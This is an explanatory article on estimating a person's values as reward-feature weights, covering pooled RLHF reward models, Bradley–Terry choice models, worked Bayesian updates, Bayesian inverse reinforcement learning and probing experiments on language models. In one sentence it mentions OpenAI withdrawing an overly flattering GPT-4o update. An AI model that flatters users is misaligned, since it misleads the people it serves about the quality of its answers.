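# Inferring a person's values as a vector of reward weights

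## What it means to write a person's values as a list of weights

An AI system that acts for people needs some measure of which results they would prefer. A common approach in robotics and chatbot training is to describe every possible result by a set of measurable properties and give each property a weight, a number that represents how much it matters to a given person. A robot carrying coffee across a desk might have one weight for keeping clear of the laptop and another for keeping the cup upright. People rarely supply these weights themselves, and most would struggle to, so the system estimates them from people's choices and tracks how uncertain its estimates are.

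### One reward model for everybody

A *reward model* is a function, usually a neural network, that scores an outcome by how much a person or group would prefer it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, build reward models from *pairwise comparisons*, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developers fit a function to many thousands of these picks so that it tends to score the picked answer higher, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

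Usually everyone's picks go into one pool, which produces a *shared reward model* for all users. One practical reason for pooling is that each person supplies very little data. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that users in PRISM, a dataset often used in this research, have an average of 5.7 conversations each. Another dataset, described in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user.

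Suppose one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another user prefers the reverse. Lee and colleagues explain that a model shared by both users averages the two signals and gives both answers nearly the same score, which satisfies neither person. Two answers that nobody has a preference between would also get nearly the same score, so the scores alone don't show whether users disagree or are indifferent.

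*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the loss with an example. If 51% of people prefer the first of two answers and 49% the second, a system that cannot tell users apart can either always give the first answer, which disappoints 49% of people every time, or mix the two in proportion, which disappoints everyone about half the time. At best, it pleases 51% of people. A system that learns who is asking before it answers could please all of them, provided each person's preference is consistent.

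Pooling people's comparisons also loses information about how much they care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a single reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that people pick an answer over the alternatives. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each gains 1 point when the grant is left out, while each of the other 20% gains 10 points when it is included. Including it gives the higher average benefit, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But leaving it out wins the Borda count by 80% to 20%, because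 each comparison records only which answer a person preferred.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this mismatch persists even with infinitely many comparisons. They propose recording how long each person takes to choose, since strong preferences tend to produce quick choices, and prove that this recovers the true population average under a standard psychological model of decision-making. But even an accurate average is a compromise. *PEBS* (2026) points out that when annotators use a 0–100 rating scale in different ways, the pooled model fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual annotator.

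How much this matters depends on how much people differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a study in which participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among responses written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country people clustered around a balanced position, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. A shared model may therefore suit many users tolerably well. Barreto and colleagues show that a shared model is the better choice when everybody agrees, because a model that distinguishes between people may need more data to reach the same accuracy. But companies serve users who disagree. After withdrawing an overly flattering update to its chatbot, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

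### Features and weights

One user provides far too little data to train a separate neural network, so the usual approach is to share most of the model across users and let only a short list of numbers vary from person to person.

A *reward feature* is a measurable property of an outcome that may matter to somebody, such as an answer's brevity or a product's price. For an outcome x, the symbol φ(x) stands for the list of its feature scores. The *weight vector* w is a list of the same length that says how much each feature counts for one person. That person's reward for x is

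r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

where k is the number of features. In words: multiply each feature score by its weight and add up the products.

For example, a chat assistant's answers might each have scores between 0 and 1 for brevity and warmth. A user asks how to prepare for a job interview. Answer A is a terse checklist, and answer B is longer and full of encouragement. Ana has a weight of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, and Ben's weights are the reverse.

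| | Brevity | Warmth | Reward for Ana | Reward for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

Ana's reward for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and her reward for B is 0.42. Ben ranks the two answers in the opposite order. They agree on which answer is short and which is warm, and differ only in w. Averaging their weights to 0.5 and 0.5 gives A a reward of 0.55 and B a reward of 0.60, close to the tie that a shared model produces.

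ChatGPT users can set a version of these weights by hand. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reported that, since December 2025, they have been able to adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, lists three settings for warmth (More, Default and Less) and specifies that a less warm answer should keep the same length and completeness. This instruction lets one property change without changing the others, as a good choice of features does in a weight vector. Ana could turn warmth down herself, whereas a system that infers weights has to work out that setting from the answers she picks.

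The formula is linear in the weights, but the features can be arbitrarily complicated. Barreto and colleagues compute theirs with a language model. In robotics, the features are often simple geometric measurements. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) score a robot arm carrying coffee on its distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and the tilt of the cup, and add up the scores along the whole path.

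The formula assumes a constant trade-off between features. For Ana, one unit of brevity always makes up for losing four units of warmth, whether the answer is ten words long or a thousand, and whether she has asked about an interview or a bereavement. Designers also have to decide which weights to allow. Merker and colleagues allow any vector whose length is at most 1, so a weight can be negative to show that a person dislikes a feature. Lee and colleagues require weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Under that rule, the weights can represent Ben as indifferent to brevity, but they can represent him as disliking it only if another feature rewards long answers.

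### From weights to choices

People do not pick the higher-reward option every time. They misread, hesitate and change their minds. Any method that works backwards from choices to weights therefore needs a *choice model*, a rule for how probable each choice is given the weights. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[w·φ(A) − w·φ(B)]))

The expression in square brackets is the gap in reward between the two options. If the gap is zero, the probability of choosing A is one half, and as the gap widens in A's favour, the probability approaches 1. The number β, here called *choice consistency*, measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. Ana's gap between A and B is 0.34. With β = 0 she picks at random. With β = 1 she picks A about 58% of the time, with β = 5 about 85%, and with β = 20 almost always. These figures also depend on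 the scale of the weights, since β multiplies the gap.

The same arithmetic shows how pooling hides disagreement. At β = 5, Ana picks A 85% of the time and Ben picks it 10% of the time. In an equal mix of their picks, A wins about 47% of the time, so two people with clear and opposite tastes look like one person with almost no preference. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* describes how the standard procedure, fitting a single Bradley–Terry model, treats real variation between users as noise around a supposedly shared ranking.

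Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss the general form of this rule under the name *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of any choice grows exponentially with β times its expected utility. They consider it useful but too charitable about human error, because it allows for random mistakes, which are more frequent when the options are close, whereas psychologists have documented systematic errors, such as judging an option differently depending on how it is framed. Merker and colleagues loosen the rule by giving every feature its own β for each question. Setting a feature's β to zero means that the person answered as though the feature did not exist, which fairly describes someone who was not paying attention to it.

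Given a choice model, the system can treat the weights as unknown and assign a probability to each possible weight vector. The *prior* is this probability before the system observes a choice. The *posterior* is the probability afterwards, which is higher than the prior for vectors that made the observed choice likely and lower for the others. If a new user picks the terse checklist, weight vectors like Ana's become more probable and vectors like Ben's less probable, but vectors like Ben's keep some probability because Ben also picks the checklist occasionally. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next choice.

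### Preferences, weights and values

The literature often conflates preferences, weights and values. A *preference*, in the narrow sense, is between two particular options, as when Ana would rather have one answer than another. A *weight* is a stable tendency that is supposed to underlie many preferences and predict new ones. *Values* in the ordinary sense are, according to the psychologist Schwartz (2022), desirable goals that motivate action, hold across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ordered by importance.

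Reward weights resemble values in some ways. Both express relative importance, and both are meant to carry over from one case to the next. Both also come to light in similar ways. Schwartz observes that people seldom notice their values until two of them conflict, and comparing a short answer with a warm one creates a small conflict of that kind.

The weights inferred from Ana's picks may not match her values. She may favour brevity because she reads on a phone while commuting, in which case her weight of 0.8 reflects her circumstances rather than a goal she would defend. She may also care a great deal about honesty, but no weight will show this unless one of the features measures honesty. Inferring her values from her picks requires assuming that stable weights produced the picks and that those weights capture what matters to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify the belief that preferences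 adequately represent human values as a basic assumption of current alignment practice. They reject it because, they argue, people construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values. Others doubt that values are weights at all. The formula works mathematically either way, but how much we can learn about a person from its output depends on whether these objections are right.

### Uncertainty about goals, large and small

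Theorists of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, arrived at probability distributions over goals by a different route. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) predicted that very intelligent machines would improve themselves repeatedly, and that the fate of human values would then depend on the machines' goals. An agent that maximises a reward signal pursues the signal, which Dewey argued would often put it in conflict with people. He proposed "value learners" instead of agents with one goal fixed in advance. In the proposal, as quoted in the LessWrong wiki entry *Value Learning*, the designer gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions (rules that assign a worth to each outcome) and a probability for each, given everything the agent has observed. The agent then acts to maximise expected value across the pool. *Motivated Value Selection*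 (Armstrong, 2015) presents the idea as an extension of ordinary machine learning from facts about the world to moral facts.

Even the toy example shows the attraction. Suppose the assistant meets a new user and considers Ana's weights and Ben's equally likely. A third answer, C, is fairly short and fairly warm. It scores 0.7 on both features, so it is worth 0.70 whichever of the two the user resembles. A system with Ana's weights built in as its goal would send A, for a reward of 0.76. If the user were like Ben, A would be worth only 0.34, and no later choice could change the system's goal. A system uncertain about the weights would send C or ask a question first.

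In a linear model, the expected reward of an answer depends only on the average of the candidate weight vectors. This average combines guesses about one person's weights and becomes more precise as that person makes choices, whereas a shared reward model remains an average over many people. The spread of the candidates around their average indicates how much the system still has to learn about the person.

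Dewey considered all of an agent's goals, a much broader subject than the tone of an answer about job interviews. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes the two ends of this range. In ambitious value learning, the system learns what a person wants over the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. In narrow value learning, it learns that someone is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones.

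Ambitious value learning is harder because it requires judgments about situations nobody has faced. People have not yet developed criteria for judging such situations, as Shah observes in *What is narrow value learning?*, and extra computing power does not solve this. Shah adds that nearly all work on preference learning aims at the narrow kind, and treats the difference as one of degree. Learning which food somebody likes is very narrow, while identifying and serving their life goals is very general. Ambitious learning is still appealing because, according to Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?*, a utility function that captured what humans care about would let a capable system do better for people than they could do for themselves, whereas imitation could at best match them. Christiano concedes that it is unclear whether anything less than ambitious learning will be enough in the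 end, but he thinks narrow learning can achieve more than it first appears to. A system could learn robust, limited aims, such as keeping its user in effective control, and continue asking questions as circumstances change.

Narrow and ambitious value learning use the same formula, w·φ(x), and differ only in the features and the range of outcomes. A good result with coffee cups or chatbot manners is therefore evidence about narrow learning, and applying it to ambitious learning requires a separate argument.

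Dewey's definition left the designer to supply a pool of candidate goals and an account of what counts as evidence about them. For a person's values, the first task is to choose the *hypothesis space*, which means deciding which weight vectors over which features the system can consider, or whether it should use weights at all. The second is to decide how the system should narrow that space, given the person's choices and the limited number of questions it can ask.

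## How each choice updates the estimate of a person's weights

Bayes' rule says how a choice should change the probability of each weight vector in the hypothesis space:

P(w | choice) = P(choice | w) × P(w) / P(choice)

P(w) is the prior. The choice model gives the *likelihood*, P(choice | w), which is the chance that a person with weights w would make this choice. P(choice) is the average likelihood over all candidate vectors, weighted by their priors. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

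### Two choices worked through

Suppose an assistant considers only three weight vectors on brevity and warmth: (1, 0) for a person who cares only about brevity, (0.5, 0.5) for one who cares equally about both, and (0, 1) for one who cares only about warmth. It treats all three as equally likely and assumes a choice consistency of β = 2.

The person picks the one of two answers that is 1 point higher on brevity and 1 point lower on warmth, a feature difference of (1, −1). The reward gap is 1 under the brevity-only vector, 0 under the balanced one and −1 under the warmth-only one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these gaps into likelihoods of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Multiplying each by its prior of one third and dividing by the total gives posterior probabilities of 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08.

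In the next comparison, the person picks an answer that is 0.5 points lower on brevity and 1 point higher on warmth, a difference of (−0.5, 1). The gaps are now −0.5, 0.25 and 1, and the likelihoods are 0.27, 0.62 and 0.88. The old posterior is now the prior, and multiplying it by these likelihoods and normalizing gives a new posterior of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16.

| | Brevity only (1, 0) | Balanced (0.5, 0.5) | Warmth only (0, 1) | Uncertainty |
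|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 bits |
| Likelihood of the pick for brevity | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | |
| Posterior | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 1.27 bits |
| Likelihood of the pick for warmth | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.88 | |
| Posterior | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.46 bits |

The last column measures uncertainty by *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p in the row. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The pick for brevity lowered the entropy from 1.58 to 1.27 bits, but the pick for warmth raised it to 1.46.

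A correct update can raise the entropy, as it did here from 1.27 to 1.46 bits. After the pick for brevity, the assistant leaned towards the brevity-only vector and gave the warmer answer a 44% chance of being picked. If the person had picked the briefer answer again, the posterior would have been 0.76, 0.22 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. Averaged over the two possible picks, the entropy after the question was 0.44 × 1.46 + 0.56 × 0.88 = 1.14 bits, so the assistant could expect the question to reduce its uncertainty by 0.13 bits.

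If the prior and the choice model are right, asking any question reduces uncertainty about the weights on average or leaves it unchanged, although a surprising answer can raise it. The expected reduction equals the *mutual information* between the answer and the weights, which is never negative. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this equivalence to decide which demonstrations to request from an expert. Mutual information can also guide the choice of questions.

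The update multiplies likelihoods, so the order of the choices does not affect the final result. If the pick for warmth had come first, the assistant would still have ended at 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. Ignoring order is reasonable if the person's weights stay fixed. If the weights changed between the two picks, the rule would blend the old weights with the new ones.

The result also depends heavily on β. If β is 0, every pick has a likelihood of one half under every vector, so the assistant learns nothing. If β is infinite, the person never errs, and each choice becomes a strict constraint on the weights. The pick for brevity would then eliminate the warmth-only vector, the pick for warmth would eliminate the brevity-only vector, and the assistant would be certain of the balanced one. But if the person clicked on the wrong answer once, their true vector could drop to a probability of zero, and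 no later evidence could restore it. The assistant also cannot determine β from choices alone, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight.

### Why the average weights are enough to act on

After these updates the assistant has three candidate vectors and must send one answer. With a linear reward the mean of the posterior is all it needs, because the expected reward of an answer x is

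E[w·φ(x)] = Σ P(w) (w·φ(x)) = (Σ P(w) w)·φ(x) = w̄·φ(x)

The features φ(x) do not depend on the weights, so they factor out of the sum, leaving the average weight vector w̄. In the example, w̄ = 0.36 × (1, 0) + 0.48 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (0.60, 0.40).

The two answers about the job interview are the checklist (0.9, 0.2) and the longer one (0.3, 0.9). At the average weights, the checklist is worth 0.62 and the longer answer 0.54, so the assistant should send the checklist. At the single most probable vector, the balanced one, the checklist is worth 0.55 and the longer answer 0.60. An assistant that used only this vector would send the longer answer and do worse on average, because it would ignore the 36% chance that the person cares only about brevity.

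In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) apply this rule to the choice among ten language models' answers to the same prompt. They used votes on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models, to estimate how much tastes vary, then simulated 200 users with tastes drawn from the estimated distribution. Their system updates its estimate after every comparison and sends the answer that scores highest at the posterior mean. It closed 29% of the gap between serving the average user's favourite answer and knowing each user's tastes exactly after 10 comparisons, and 58% after 40. The simulated users choose exactly as the system assumes they do, so these figures show how fast the updating works under favourable conditions.

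The mean weight vector is enough only for maximising expected reward. An assistant that puts all its probability on the balanced vector and one that splits it evenly between the brevity-only and warmth-only vectors have the same mean and send the same answers, but only the second could gain by asking a question. A system designed to avoid very bad results for the person also needs the spread of the distribution.

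The mean can also fall short when the system uses the weights for something other than scoring. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of language models, each trained to do well on one reward feature, and blends their parameters in proportion to a person's estimated weights. The posterior mean minimizes the expected squared error in the weights. But the resulting blend is the best one for the person only under the paper's explicit assumption that blending in proportion to someone's true weights produces the model that person would like most.

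With 100 comparisons from each simulated persona, blends based on the posterior mean beat an equal blend in 91.7% of decided contests on summaries of radiology reports, 77.1% on image captions and 64.3% on stories. Maximum likelihood ignores the prior and uses the single weight vector that best fits the choices. Its weights varied more from one sample of comparisons to another, but the personas often preferred the resulting outputs to those based on the posterior mean.

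### Weights that can take any value

A system can list three candidate weight vectors, or a few hundred, and update the probability of each. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) does this to match users with language models, keeping a probability for each of a finite set of possible objectives and applying the same rule after every comparison. But the list grows quickly with the number of features. If each weight can take five values, four features give 625 vectors and eight give 390,625. If the weights can take any value, P(choice) becomes an integral over the whole space, and with logistic choices this integral generally has no exact formula. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior, in three main ways.

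*Sampling* draws many weight vectors, with each region of the space represented in proportion to its posterior probability. In the usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, the program repeatedly proposes a step from the current vector to a new one and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of their posterior probabilities. P(choice) cancels out of this ratio, so the program never has to compute it. The average of the vectors approximates the posterior mean, and their spread shows the uncertainty.

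Shen and colleagues sample the weights together with the consistency of the person's choices. In simulations, their 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulated choices came from the same choice model and prior that the method assumes, so the result confirms that the computation is sound but does not show that the intervals would be as reliable for real people.

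A *Gaussian* or *Laplace approximation* is much faster. The program fits a bell curve at the posterior's peak, with a width that depends on how sharply the posterior falls away from it. This works well only when the posterior has a single, roughly symmetrical peak. Fradkin and colleagues use it for tastes in style, which can be positive or negative. A user's weight on accuracy cannot be negative in their model, so they give it a finite list of possible values, fit a separate bell curve for each value and average the results.

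*Variational* methods take a family of simple distributions, often Gaussians, and adjust the parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. This replaces the integral with an optimisation problem, which suits neural networks. Lee and colleagues train a network to convert each of a user's comparisons into a Gaussian over a space of preferences, then multiply these Gaussians. The product is another Gaussian, whose precision (1 divided by its variance) is the sum of the individual precisions. Every extra comparison therefore narrows the estimate, even if it contradicts all the earlier ones. Multiplying Gaussians in this way could not reproduce the rise in uncertainty from 1.27 to 1.46 bits in the worked example, so a user with contradictory choices may look better understood than they are.

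### Demonstrations, corrections and remarks

People reveal what they want in many ways besides picking one of two options. A designer can apply Bayes' rule to any of these behaviours if they specify a likelihood, which is how probable the behaviour would be under each weight vector.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general recipe. They treat every piece of behaviour as a choice c from a set of options C, which the person may never have seen laid out:

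P(c | w) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. A push or a sentence has no reward of its own, so the function ψ translates each option into a course of action that the reward function can score. When there are only two options and no translation is needed, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

| Feedback | Options the person is assumed to have | What the system scores |
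|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outcomes on offer | The outcome itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have taken | The path itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The path up to that moment, followed by standing still |
| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | The average over paths that fit the words |

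Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, their choice can show that they want the robot to keep off the rug, but not whether they care about the goal. A demonstration of the same path also shows that the goal matters, because the person could have gone somewhere else. The demonstration rules out more weight vectors because it is chosen from a larger set of alternatives. However, the designer has to guess this set and may get it wrong. If a person never thought of a shorter route, the formula still counts their path as a rejection of it.

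Robotics researchers first used pushes only to correct the robot's current movement. They later treated pushes as evidence about the weights, and then began tracking uncertainty about those weights. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes this work and extends it to cases where the person moves objects in the scene instead of pushing the robot. Multiplying the likelihoods of separate picks, as in the worked example, assumes that the picks are independent given the weights. This assumption can fail for a series of pushes, because someone who pushes a robot arm twice may intend the second push to complete the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore assigns a single likelihood to the whole sequence.

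Remarks need a model of how people talk. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The booking alone suggests that the traveller may like both JetBlue and high prices. But the traveller named the airline, which suggests that the airline mattered and leaves their view of prices open. Lin and colleagues assume that speakers have two aims, to get the right flight now and to describe their preferences for later, and they mix the two in the likelihood:

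P(remark | w) = α P(remark | the flight they want now) + (1 − α) P(remark | w alone)

The number α sets how much the speaker is thinking only of the current booking. The model was tested on 813 games between paired crowdworkers. In each game, one player had a secret weight vector over eight flight features and guided the other towards the right bookings. The full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated remarks only as descriptions of a flight.

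After each remark, the "pragmatic" model in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) also lowers the weights of all the features the speaker did not mention, on the principle that people talk about what is relevant. This makes sense for a teacher explaining a task, but a traveller who says only "JetBlue" may still care about the price, and the rule would gradually erase that preference from the estimate.

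*QuickLAP* (2025) updates the estimate of a person's weights using both their physical corrections and their remarks. A language model first translates each remark into a suggested shift in the weights, because modelling every sentence a person might say is not feasible. The method then assigns a likelihood to this shift and uses it in the same update as the physical correction. If the language model misreads the remark, it adds misleading evidence about the person to the update.

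### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from 2007 to 2026

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour that unfolds over many steps, such as driving or playing a game. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) replaced the search for one reward function with a posterior distribution over all of them, because behaviour rarely has a single explanation. In the paper's example, an agent keeps choosing an action that leads to one of three places with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The agent might be trying to reach any of the three, and seeing it repeat the action would not show which.

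A step in a multi-step task may earn no reward itself and matter only for what it makes possible later. Ramachandran and Amir therefore base the likelihood on the *Q-value*, Q*(s, a), the total future reward a person can expect if they take action a in situation s and act optimally from then on. The probability of an action grows exponentially with β times its Q-value. Their reward function has a separate number for each situation, which amounts to a weight vector with one feature per situation.

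They also proved that the argument about average weights holds for long-term plans. For any fixed plan, the expected total reward is a linear function of the rewards in each situation. The plan that is best for the average reward function therefore has the highest expected total reward under the posterior. A system can compute the average and plan for it once, without considering each candidate reward function separately.

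Computing the posterior was the difficult part, because a sampler has to evaluate a very large number of candidate reward functions. Evaluating each one requires its Q-values, which depend on the optimal plan for that candidate. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the computation by moving between neighbouring reward functions and correcting the previous plan only when it stopped being optimal. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, their method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier technique that returned a single answer. Later Bayesian methods still scaled poorly beyond small grids.

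Much of the progress since then has come from reversing the calculation. It takes a lot of planning to get from rewards to Q-values, but the opposite direction is simple:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount on future rewards. The reward for a step is the total value of taking it minus the discounted value of the next situation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, a sampler that avoids the repeated planning by exploring possible Q-values and then deriving the rewards from them. Sampling is still slow when there are many dimensions. AVRIL, a variational method from 2021, was much faster, but it kept only one estimate of the Q-values and so lost much of the uncertainty.

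In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas into a method called QVIRL. A neural network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the Q-values, including how they vary together, and the equation above converts this distribution into an approximate one over rewards. They compared the three methods on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations on each grid. The table shows how often each method's 90% intervals contained the true reward, and how well a plan based on its average inferred reward performed, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal.

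| | True reward inside the 90% interval | Performance of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (sampling) | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL (variational, 2026) | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL (variational, 2021) | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow, and its plans did worse than random behaviour. QVIRL came close to the sampler on both measures. It was also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw screen images. After 20 demonstrations of each game, it scored 19.7 in *Pong* and 701 in *Space Invaders*, against 20.0 and 740 for a strong method that produces no posterior. No sampler is available to check its uncertainty in games of that size, so the evidence for its calibration comes from the small grids. The demonstrators in the grids and the Atari games were programs that followed the assumed choice rule.

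The grids also show that keeping the whole posterior, rather than only its mean, lets a system plan for the worst cases. When the researchers used ValueWalk's samples to choose a plan that did as well as possible in the worst tenth of cases, the average result in those cases rose from 59.9 to 62.1, while the average over the whole posterior fell from 112.1 to 107.7.

### Whether language models update this way unaided

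A chatbot does not normally carry out these calculations explicitly. It predicts the next words from the conversation so far, but it might still behave as though it were updating a posterior. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does.

The experiment used a simplified version of the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues. Each flight has a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of these four features, which gives 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to all four. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. After each round, the researchers measured how often the assistant picked the right flight in 100 new sets of three.

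The space is small enough for exact updating, so the researchers built a "Bayesian Assistant" that starts with all 624 users equally likely and recommends flights by the posterior mean. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. The language models did much worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro reaching 51% after five rounds, GPT-4.1 Mini 42% and Gemma 2 9B 37%. Most models barely improved after the first round, and telling them to reason step by step or extending the task to 30 rounds didn't help much. When 720 people played the assistant, their accuracy rose from 39% to 47%.

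The models also seemed to infer more about the user's preferences than their flight choices reflected. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B to rate the user's preferences on a scale and calculated the best flight from its ratings, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how newer models that reason at length before answering would perform.

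The researchers then trained three of the smaller models on example conversations. One version of each model learned from an assistant that always recommended the correct flight, and another learned from the Bayesian Assistant, which often recommended the wrong one, especially in early rounds. For all three models, the version that learned from the Bayesian Assistant performed better, as the results for Gemma 2 9B illustrate.

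| Accuracy after five rounds | No extra training | Trained on true answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

A likely explanation is that the correct answer in the first round depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, so a model trained on correct answers is given recommendations that nobody could have worked out from the conversation. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses depend only on what the user has shown so far, so a model can learn from them how evidence relates to recommendations. Models trained only on flights carried this skill over to hotels and to real products in a simulated web shop. The web shop result is more impressive because the products have free-text descriptions and nobody has written down an exact hypothesis space for them.

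Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights in five rounds. Every assistant that had done well with simulated users, including the exact Bayesian one, was much less accurate with these people, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the start but never improved. According to van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often make simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight, which is a good guess for many real travellers.

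The models trained on Bayesian guesses improved with each round and outperformed the Bayesian Assistant. The assistant's assumptions help explain its weaker performance. Its prior gives equal probability to preferring expensive flights and preferring cheap ones, and its choice model uses an infinite β, so a single inconsistent choice reduces a weight vector's probability to zero. The result is therefore evidence against that prior and choice model, but it does not show that Bayesian updating with a realistic β would also have performed worse than the trained models.

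Accuracy alone does not show whether a trained model holds anything like a posterior. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the internals of the same Gemma models. They first measured how often each version recommended the flight that exact updating would recommend, whether or not the user wanted that flight. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed 84% of the time, the one trained on true answers 69%, and the original model about as often as chance. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version, as Bayes' rule requires.

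They next trained linear classifiers, called *probes*, to predict the Bayesian Assistant's posterior from the model's internal activity. In both trained versions, the posterior became partly readable from about layers 15 to 25 of the model's 42, and the probes were more accurate in the version trained on Bayesian guesses. They found no sign of the posterior in the original model.

A model can contain such information without using it, so the researchers also altered the model's internal activity to match a different belief about the user, such as that the user strongly prefers low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The version trained on Bayesian guesses responded correctly 77% of the time. The version trained on true answers did so 52% of the time, which the researchers consider close to chance, so it apparently made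 little use of the beliefs that the probes found.

Another test used the beliefs read by the probes to calculate the best flight exactly. For the version trained on Bayesian guesses, this raised agreement with the Bayesian choice only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining errors come from inaccurate beliefs rather than from how it acts on them. For the version trained on true answers, agreement rose by 9 percentage points.

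Even the better version seems to rely less on the worked example's method, in which each posterior becomes the next prior, than on gathering the evidence from all the rounds at once. When the researchers restricted the flow of information inside the model so that it could only update round by round, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When it could only gather the evidence all at once, agreement fell to 68%. Both methods give the same posterior under Bayes' rule, but neither alone accounts for the model's full performance.

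## How to choose the next question

An assistant that asks questions can choose which options a person compares, and some comparisons reveal far more than others. A choice between two options has two possible outcomes, so on average it can reduce uncertainty about the weights by at most 1 bit. With four features and five possible values per weight, there are 625 possible vectors. If all are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 625 ≈ 9.3 bits, so it requires at least 10 comparisons even if the person never errs. With eight features, it requires at least 19 comparisons.

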